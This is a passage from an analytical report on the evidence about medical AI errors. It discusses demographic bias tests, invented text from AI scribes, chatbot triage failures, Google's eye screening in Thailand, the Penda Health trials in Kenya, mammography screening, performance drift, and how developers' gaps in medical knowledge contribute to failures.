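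The NHS researchers also tested for bias by adding one line to each record, giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. Nothing else changed, so any consistent difference in the advice had to come from that line. They found none, with average scores of 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. Larger experiments of the same kind have found differences.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 500 emergency cases. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version that gave no identity and 23 that described the patient as, for example, Black, unhoused, transgender or rich. The models gave 432,000 answers in total to four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which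 tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed.

The mental health question produced the largest differences. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment when the patient was unhoused than when the case did not mention identity, and Qwen 2 72B was 36% more likely to do so for bisexual patients. Only two of the nine models rated urgency significantly differently for any group, and the gaps were about 3%. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients.

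In April 2025, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* announced a larger version of the study, with 1,000 cases in 32 versions and more than 1.7 million outputs. All nine models tested showed the same pattern, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

These experiments show that a model treats identical symptoms differently, but they can't show which of its answers is right, because the patients are invented and have no outcomes to check the answers against. Nor is more care always better. A hospital might reasonably admit a patient because he has no home to recover in, but it is much harder to justify giving a patient with chest pain a mental health assessment because he is bisexual.

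MedGuard, a test published in 2026, had 16 models predict a patient's risk of death or cost of care, then changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. A model passed a question if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026).

But half of these questions asked about cost, and the audit of the American care-management program found that Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. A model that predicts different costs by race may therefore be accurate. The low scores show that race changes the models' answers, but not how often the change is a mistake. Instructions to behave safely had little or inconsistent effect on MedGuard scores, much as the instruction about tablet strengths failed in the ramipril case.

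### One stigmatising detail in an emergency record

An experiment using real patients' records can get around the missing outcomes. For a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used emergency records from two teaching hospitals, Stanford's in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and had three open-source language models choose who should be seen first. With only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance at picking the patient who would get worse, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

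The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department worsened the choices of every model at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it switched the model's choice from the patient who was about to get worse to the one who stayed well. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

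Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This conflicts less with the earlier experiment than it may seem to, because identity had its smallest effect on urgency there too. The researchers suggest that the models have absorbed an existing stigma from clinical language, since emergency staff also tend to take "frequent flyers" less seriously.

The study also compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions, and the stigmatising ones did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. First author Philip Jarrett concluded that "Wording matters," but the paired descriptions differ in more than wording. One pair set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor should respond differently to those two patients. If anything, the patient who injected heroin today is in more danger, so a model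 that moves that patient down the queue is wrong whether it reacted to the words or to the facts.

In the study, the models compared two people at a time, which is simpler than managing a full waiting room, and no hospital was using them to sort patients. Results varied widely between models, so a hospital that wants such a tool would have to repeat the test on the model it plans to buy.

### Invented passages in transcripts and notes

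AI scribes draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. They transcribe the speech and then summarise the transcript, and either step can add something that nobody said.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper as it was in 2023. Whisper transcribed most audio clips accurately, but in about 1% it added whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of these additions, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a false association. They were more common when the speaker paused for a long time. Long pauses are common in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so the errors disadvantage patients who already find it hard to make themselves understood. The recordings were not medical consultations, so the rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

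A consultation is much longer than a clip, so the risk of invented text is higher. If a visit consisted of 50 clips and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 40% of visits would contain at least one instance. The doctor would have to find it in a page of fluent, otherwise correct text.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports how well GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the records of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. GPT-4 misstated information in 10% of its summaries, invented information in 42% and left out something clinically relevant in 47%. A third of its summaries had no errors.

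Invented information was most common in the plan section of the summaries, which sets out next steps, while omissions were mostly in the history and physical examination. Errors scored an average of 0.57 on a harm scale that went up to 7, and only three reached the level of potential permanent harm. The summaries were based on written records, so these results don't cover transcription errors.

It is hard to tell from frequency alone whether omissions or inventions are worse. Normand and colleagues cite a study of AI-written consultation notes in which inventions were far more likely than omissions to matter clinically. But omissions can be harder to catch, because a doctor who reads only the summary sees no sign that anything is missing.

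### Consumer health chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Patients read its answers with no clinician in between. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. Three physicians had decided the correct level of urgency beforehand.

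| Correct advice | Share of answers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Non-urgent | 35.2% |
| Semi-urgent | 93.0% |
| Urgent | 76.9% |
| Emergency | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health made its most serious mistakes in emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency answers, it advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care, according to The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases*. The missed conditions included early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

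The finding that ChatGPT Health missed about half of emergencies is based on 64 answers to only four scenarios, with 16 answers for each. A chatbot that always recognised two of these emergencies and always missed the other two would score 50%, which is close to the result. The test shows that ChatGPT Health can miss a particular kind of emergency repeatedly, but four scenarios are too few to estimate what share of all emergencies it would miss.

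epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of ChatGPT shifting towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when a scenario played down the symptoms. That would raise a 5% chance of such a shift to about 38%. Real patients often play down their symptoms, so this weakness could matter more in ordinary use than in the test. Messages directing people to crisis support also appeared inconsistently when a scenario involved suicidal thoughts. Race and gender had no significant effect.

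Other tools have done better. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a tool for doctors. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care. Half of the study's 50 scenarios were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have been right 50% of the time.

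Language models can also be more robust than older prediction models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for emergency triage. The language models performed better when patients differed from those in the training data or when some information was missing, two of the conditions in which many of the earlier tools failed.

### Hard cases for recent models

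Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven recent systems on harder material in *ClinEdge*, a set of 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic and nearly all with an X-ray or scan. Doctors chose the cases, and each has a feature they expected to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. The systems were ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot in its Think Deeper mode, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2.0, all in their publicly available versions at the highest reasoning setting.

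An orthopaedic surgeon graded each answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed. The best systems passed eight of the 32 cases and the worst passed five, a difference that could be due to chance.

All seven systems failed a case involving a 73-year-old woman whose knee hurt after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most diagnosed a fracture near the implant but disagreed about which bone was broken, although they had the same single X-ray. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the surgeon noted was unnecessary. Another patient's X-ray showed a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap, but only two systems found both. Several seem to have stopped after the first finding.

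In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so asking a second chatbot would often have confirmed the first one's error. No system expressed uncertainty in a case it failed. They also tended to recommend too much treatment, such as surgery for patients who did not need it.

ClinEdge is weak evidence of how often these systems fail in general, because its cases were chosen to be hard. It also can't show how the systems compare with doctors, because no doctors took the test. ClinEdge's developers may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private. They presented six of the scenarios in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one format and failed the other. They attribute this to the format, but chance may explain some of the 16, because each system answered each version only once and some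 gave different answers to an identical case on different days. The companies that make the systems have since released newer versions of several of them.

### Older faults that have faded

Plain errors have become less common as models have improved. In Kornblith's study, 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries had no errors, compared with 33% of GPT-4's. Normand and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 32% and the later o3 scored 60% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI's researchers built with 262 physicians.

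Early language models also repeated discredited ideas about race, such as those behind the race-adjusted formulas for kidney function. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues found that four leading commercial models repeated such claims, as *Same child, different risk* recounts. The more recent triage tests found little or no effect of race, which suggests that the problem has at least become smaller. But in those tests the models judged how urgently a patient needed care, not how to calculate kidney function, and MedGuard's results show that race can still change a prediction. Researchers would have to put the 2023 questions to current models to find out whether the old claims are gone.

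## When do a tool's errors reach patients?

When a tool gives a wrong answer, the clinician may ignore it, correct it or act on it. Patients can also be harmed when the answer is right, for example if a tool finds eye disease in more people than the nearest specialist has time to treat. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a path from a fault in the data or design to the tool's output, then to the clinician's response, the change in care and the harm. To learn what happened after the output, researchers have to watch people using the tool or follow the patients.

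### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness if not caught early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy each year, but the country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients.

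*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and usually heard back one to two weeks later. The whole process could take up to ten weeks.

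Google's software identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in tests and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. Google installed it in 11 clinics in two provinces. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google's researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months to watch nurses screen patients and to interview the nurses. A parallel study measured the tool's accuracy.

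Most of the problems researchers found came from rejected images, not misdiagnosis. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, which was sensible because a blurred or dark picture can hide disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the eye was healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures.

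The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. Some patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and one nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". Connection problems led some clinics to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

Rejected images can delay care for other patients. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people, and the tool rejects the pictures of 200 and finds disease in 80 of the other 800. If every rejected patient needs a specialist, the clinic makes 280 referrals instead of 80. A specialist who can see 40 patients a week takes seven weeks to see them all instead of two, and some of the 80 people with disease wait behind healthy people whose photographs were too dark.

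The usual accuracy figures would not show this delay if researchers calculated them only from images the tool accepted. Google had earlier tested an algorithm of this kind on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all gradable. The tool could deliver its quick result only if nurses could take sharp photographs, the connection could carry them and a referral placed little burden on the patient. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later reported that the company's experience had overturned the beliefs that strong results in a controlled test guarantee strong results in real clinics and that AI fits easily into existing routines. In SPIE's *From code to clinic*, Dale Webster of Google admits to sometimes defaulting to a "technology-first" approach, looking for a problem to which a new technique might apply.

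During the study, the team changed its rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey. The tool also let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. Several nurses hoped the tool would support their judgement in front of senior doctors, who "don't believe us", as one told the researchers.

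Google has since expanded the programme. The model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by October 2024, when Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announced licences for three partners in India and Thailand. The partners aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, about one million of them in Thailand through the company Perceptra, according to Wang's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (2025).

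These totals count screenings, not patients who received treatment in time. Evidence on follow-up from AI-supported eye screening more generally is encouraging. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people screened this way were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up. But if attendance rose from 20% to 40%, for example, six in ten patients would still miss the appointment.

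### Ignored advice and trusted advice

The Thai nurses could see when the tool had failed, because it gave them no result. A wrong result that looks plausible is harder to handle, and clinicians can make opposite mistakes in response.

Clinicians sometimes stop paying attention to a tool's alerts. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that staff at Duke University's hospital, overwhelmed by notifications, had learned to dismiss an early system of pop-up sepsis alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite similar evidence from colonoscopy, where doctors became less responsive to a computer's prompts over a series of procedures. Ignoring a false alert does no harm, but a doctor who has stopped reading alerts also misses the correct ones.

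The other is to trust the tool too much. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise, advice from a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also received image-based explanations of the advice, but these did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that such explanations show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not whether the model interpreted them correctly. A highlighted patch of lung looks reasonable beside a diagnosis of pneumonia even if the patient has heart failure.

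*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making a tool's errors after they stop using it. In the study, 169 psychology students decided whether each of 60 tissue samples was diseased by judging whether it had more dark or light cells. Half of the students also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which were right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten whose cells split 40 to 60. The students could have caught every mistake by looking carefully.

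Students with the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, about three times the average of 0.7 for students working alone. The advised students overruled the AI on nearly eight of the ten, so they were not simply obeying it. Students who thought the AI was more accurate tended to make more of its errors.

In a second experiment with 199 people, the assisted group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. They kept making the AI's errors on those 25. If the same happens in hospitals, switching off a biased tool won't immediately remove its bias from care. Trained clinicians may resist a tool's bias better than students, but their cases are also harder, and they can rarely check an answer as simply as the students could, by counting coloured cells.

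Newer work has not produced a simple remedy for overreliance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one method that reduces it by withholding some of the AI's recommendations, and a 2026 meta-analysis which found that working with a language model may help on some tasks, with substantial uncertainty about most outcomes. Overreliance is also not universal. In a Google experiment with simulated patients, nurse practitioners and physician associates appeared to do better with an AI system's help than more highly trained doctors did. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the doctors' greater confidence in their own plans, which were no better.

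### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues studied AI advice given during real consultations at Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added an "AI Consult" button to its records system. When an officer pressed it, the system sent the patient's details, without identifying information, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned suggestions about diagnosis, tests and treatment.

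Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the advice followed local guidelines. In 50 consultations the model had invented or misread something. For example, it expanded "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where lower readings are normal.

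115 consultations included a potentially harmful recommendation. The most common faults were recommending an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) and failing to consider an important diagnosis (37 cases).

| What happened | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Physicians reviewed the advice | 1,469 |
| The advice included a harmful recommendation | 115 |
| The officer's final notes adopted it fully | 25 |
| The final notes adopted it partly | 42 |
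| Follow-up found that the patient came to harm as a result | 0 |

The AI also prevented mistakes. The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the notes that officers wrote before consulting it, and its advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 of them. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its detailed results list 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated.

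Officers adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, but the AI's advice led them to fix only 22% of their own risky notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. Part of the gap may come from inertia. An audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. Officers adopted that kind of advice by changing nothing, which they did in 62% of all consultations. Correcting a mistake takes extra work and trust in the tool. In a parallel study, officers said they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested drugs or tests that their clinics did not have.

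### The trial of 9,691 patients

From April to July 2025 the same clinics ran a randomised trial of a newer version (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI. The new version still used GPT-4o but checked each record automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Its instructions also directed it towards Kenyan treatment guidelines.

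The trial measured treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. Independent physicians who did not know whether the officer had used the AI decided which events qualified. Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is not a statistically significant difference.

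The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently among the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If failures are more common at one clinic than another, an uneven split distorts the raw rates.

Reviewing physicians judged that officers with the AI chose an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often than those without it. The two groups had 33 hospital admissions or deaths in total, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Physicians judged 918 of 1,000 red-alert responses from the tool to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 195 and rejected 232.

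The two studies are compatible because the safety review measured how often the advice was dangerous, while the trial measured whether patients did better or worse overall. By then, officers had rejected some advice, good suggestions had offset bad ones, and many minor illnesses had got better regardless.

By a rough calculation, the remaining effect could be a net reduction of less than one treatment failure per 1,000 patients. In the safety review, harmful advice reached the final notes in about 46 consultations per 1,000, and the AI reduced an existing risk in about 80. If one in 50 of these risks led to a treatment failure, the AI would cause about 0.9 failures per 1,000 patients and prevent 1.6. The trial was too small to detect that difference. Its designers chose a size that could detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and its result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer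 failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

So the trial makes a large harm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the harmful recommendations hurt some patients. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite. The newer version of the tool may also have given fewer harmful recommendations than the one in the safety review. Both studies took place in well-equipped urban clinics with regular audits, where colleagues and supervisors had more chances to catch a mistake than they would in a remote clinic.

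### A perfect tool or unaided care?

The AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations, while 37% of the officers' own notes raised a safety concern. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the AI gave its advice after reading the notes, and officers may have consulted it mostly about difficult patients. But the patients in those clinics would not otherwise have received perfect care, so a hospital deciding whether to use a tool should ask how its patients would fare without it.

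Breast screening offers the clearest large comparison of this kind. European screening programmes commonly use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared double reading with AI-supported reading, in which software helped decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

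| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers missed at screening | 19.5% | 26.2% |

AI-supported reading raised no more false alarms than two radiologists working without AI. It missed nearly one cancer in five, while the two radiologists missed more than one in four. Among 1,000 women with breast cancer, the AI-supported method would find the cancer at screening in about 67 more. In interim results, it had also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the trial.

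The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused illness. Fewer interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, would be better evidence of benefit because they include tumours that the last screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Average results can also hide a shift in risk from some patients to others. Suppose, in 1,000 women with cancer, AI support finds 90 tumours that two radiologists would have missed and misses 23 they would have found. It finds 67 more tumours overall, but the 23 women are worse off. If those women mostly belong to one subgroup, the tool is biased against that subgroup even though it improves care overall.

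A tool that improves on unaided care is not always good enough. The program that ranked patients by expected cost may well have helped more people than no program would have, but its maker could have trained it to predict illness instead. If a better version is feasible, patients have a fair complaint when the hospital keeps using the worse one.

### Performance drift

A comparison is valid only for the patients and practice the researchers studied. Even if nobody alters the software, a tool's accuracy can change after launch because the patients, equipment or staff habits have changed, which is called performance drift. Google drew the same lesson from its eye-screening work.

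Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. Over time its positive predictive value fell and its false positives rose, so staff who acted on its output would have spent more effort for each patient they helped.

The invented hospital from the start of the report has 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Either of two simple changes could lower the tool's positive predictive value.

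| | Ill patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The illness becomes rarer | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Scores rise for everyone | 50 | 42 | 133 | 24% |

In the second row, the tool works exactly as before, but fewer patients are ill. In the third, the scores of ill and healthy patients alike have risen, as could happen if doctors started ordering more tests and the model counted each test as a danger sign. Sensitivity rises slightly to 84%, but specificity falls to 86%. False alerts barely increase when an illness becomes rarer, so a marked rise in them, like the one among veterans, suggests that the scores or the patients' records have changed as well.

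The AUC would probably stay the same if the illness became rarer or everyone's score rose, because neither change alters how the tool ranks ill patients against healthy ones. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a study of models that predict acute kidney injury. It found that drift varied and that updating a model could improve its performance.

Manufacturers also update the software. In one 2026 analysis, 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received a version update, and public records did not fully link those versions to later reports of harm. A hospital may therefore be using a different version from the one researchers tested, and may be unable to tell which version an old report describes.

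Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for long periods may lose some of their own skill. They would then be less likely to notice when the tool became less accurate, and they would provide worse care without it than they did before the clinic adopted it.

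## How much do developers' gaps in medical knowledge explain?

A doctor or nurse could have spotted several of the faults described so far. A radiologist recognises a toddler's chest on an X-ray at once, and a ward nurse knows that an antibiotic order usually means someone already suspects an infection. Cases like these have encouraged the simple explanation that the developers did not know enough medicine. On this view, a team that doesn't know how doctors treat a disease, how hospitals code it and how staff record it will choose the wrong label, miss a shortcut or set a threshold that no ward can work with.

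A gap in developers' medical knowledge explains an error only if somebody knew the missing fact when the developers made their choice, the developers didn't, and knowing it could have changed their decision. A team that knew about a weakness and went ahead because a customer was waiting did not fail through ignorance. Ignorance is easy to blame in hindsight, because a missing fact looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. The public record of most cases doesn't show who knew what, so much of the evidence comes from interviews.

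### What developers report about their own projects

In mid-2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses in which mistakes can do serious harm, for the paper *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The interviewees were engineers, company founders and researchers, not practising doctors. Nineteen worked on health, the largest group, and the others on subjects such as crops, loans and wildlife poaching. The interviews covered data cascades, the paper's term for early faults in data that cause trouble much later. About 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one.

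The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. The table gives the number of people who reported each, worked out from the published percentages.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little expertise in the subject | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting incentives among partners | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
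| Missing documentation | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Lack of expertise came second, at 43%. Engineers described choosing which records to discard, values to correct and files to merge without knowing the field well enough to judge. They worked with experts mostly to collect data or to find out why a finished model was performing badly. One team predicting where poachers would strike learned from patrollers only after deployment that its data was missing most past attacks.

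These figures are self-reported and count the people who mentioned a problem, not the failures it caused. Developers who never discovered what they had overlooked could not report it, so 43% may be too low. The regional gap is also hard to interpret because the American teams mostly started from existing data, while the Indian and African teams mostly collected their own and so had more decisions to get wrong.

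Whether the most common cause counts as a gap in medical knowledge depends on how broadly that knowledge is defined. One interviewee who worked on health in India said that a drop of oil or water can blur an image enough for a model to mistake the blur for cancer. Another said that errors occur when eye cameras are not serviced every 12 months. A technician would know both facts. If domain knowledge includes everything that anyone in a clinic knows, gaps in it explain nearly every failure, but that explanation no longer helps a developer decide whom to ask.

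### Gaps that remain when hospitals collect the data

In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) looked for bias in AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish national project on age-related conditions such as Parkinson's disease and hearing loss. They interviewed an unstated number of collaborators and examined some of the descriptive data about participants. Hospitals ran the studies, so medical knowledge was readily available.

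The clearest oversight was in the hearing-loss study, which sorted participants by standard occupational categories that had no entry for homemakers. When the project added one, it covered 35% of the women and none of the men. The comparison group also had more education than the other groups. People with less education more often work in noisy places such as factories, so a model could confuse the effects of a job with those of a disease.

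Other problems had little to do with gaps in medical knowledge. The healthy volunteers tended to be younger than the Parkinson's patients, which could lead a model to treat signs of age as signs of disease. The researchers would have known that Parkinson's patients are mostly old, but healthy old people are hard to recruit. Most participants came from cities because the hospitals were there. Arias-Duart and colleagues describe risks in the data but do not link any of them to a failure in a finished model.

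### Five tools with expert labels

Developers' gaps in medical knowledge do not seem to explain all the problems with medical AI, because problems can remain even when doctors label the data. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe one such case in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* For 11 months in 2019, they followed the radiology department of a large American hospital as it considered five AI tools. They observed 31 meetings, conducted 22 interviews and studied 23 managers, most of whom still read scans themselves.

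A hospital tried five AI tools on its own patients. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer on mammograms and on ultrasound. Each had high published accuracy, and qualified experts had supplied the labels, but all five fell short of the hospital's expectations. One manager said the brain tumour tool's outlines took in "half the scalp".

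The managers looked for reasons by comparing the tools with their own way of working. A radiologist who finds something odd on a mammogram weighs it against many other sources of information, such as an ultrasound scan, before deciding how worrying it is, but the mammogram tool used only a single image. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' "know-what", the answer that goes into a label, from their "know-how", the practice by which they reach it. The developers had used the know-what and left out the know-how.

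The answers were also less reliable than they looked. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but hospitals use different atlases, and a radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. For the trial of the chest X-ray tool, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many patients moved up the queue. Even with good advice from doctors, a developer elsewhere could not have known that this hospital would make that choice.

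One weakness of the trials is that the hospital judged the tools against its own radiologists. It compared the brain tumour outlines with one senior specialist's, and the bone age estimates with the average of two readings. Some of the disappointing results may therefore reflect disagreement between two sets of experts, although that can't explain a tumour outline that includes the scalp.

### Who is on the teams

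Some researchers argue that the background of the whole team matters, not just its medical training. In *Introducing the Team Card*, Modise, Avanaki and colleagues (2025) propose that medical AI projects document who their members are, how training and experience may shape their choices, and what the team does to catch blind spots. They cite an authorship analysis that found medical AI papers come mainly from centres in the United States and China, and expect such groups to share assumptions that no member will question.

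Modise and colleagues' evidence that mixed teams do better comes from other settings, including business management and the citation of scientific papers. The idea is still a hypothesis for medical AI, and the cards are partly meant to collect data to test it. Modise and colleagues also noticed that their own group's social variety did not by itself produce different ways of thinking, which they had to develop by questioning one another.

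One study gives more direct evidence of what people outside the development team can add. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Sixty-six compared patients by demographic traits such as sex, race or age, and only ten by clinical traits such as other illnesses. The researchers then spoke to 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's hospital system was considering. One predicts whether a repeat blood test is worth ordering, another looks for a rare heart disease in recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and the third predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days.

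The interviewees identified 11 groups of patients who might be treated unfairly, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances. A developer who checked only sex and race would have missed most of these groups. The interviews can't show that the tools work worse for the 11 groups, which would take a comparison of predictions with outcomes, but developers can't make that comparison until someone tells them which groups to compare.

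### Watson for Oncology

The best-known case against blaming developers' gaps in medical knowledge is a tool trained by some of the world's most experienced cancer doctors. In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York agreed to train IBM's Watson system to help treat cancer patients. The product, Watson for Oncology, took in a patient's details and returned a list of treatments, with recommendations in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. Hospitals on five continents signed up, and by 2018 IBM said 230 hospitals were using its cancer tools.

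The news outlet STAT investigated the product in September 2017, in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Its reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session with three of the hospital's cancer specialists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had to say what Watson should recommend when a cancer survives six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon doubted that removing the bladder would help such patients live longer, and the radiation specialist pointed out that no trial settled the question. The doctors still had to choose the colours Watson would use to rate the treatments.

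Watson learned to recommend the treatments that these doctors preferred, as a proxy for the treatments that work best. It did not learn from patients' outcomes. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias", saying that the hospital's experience was the next best thing to trials. The head of IBM's health division, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

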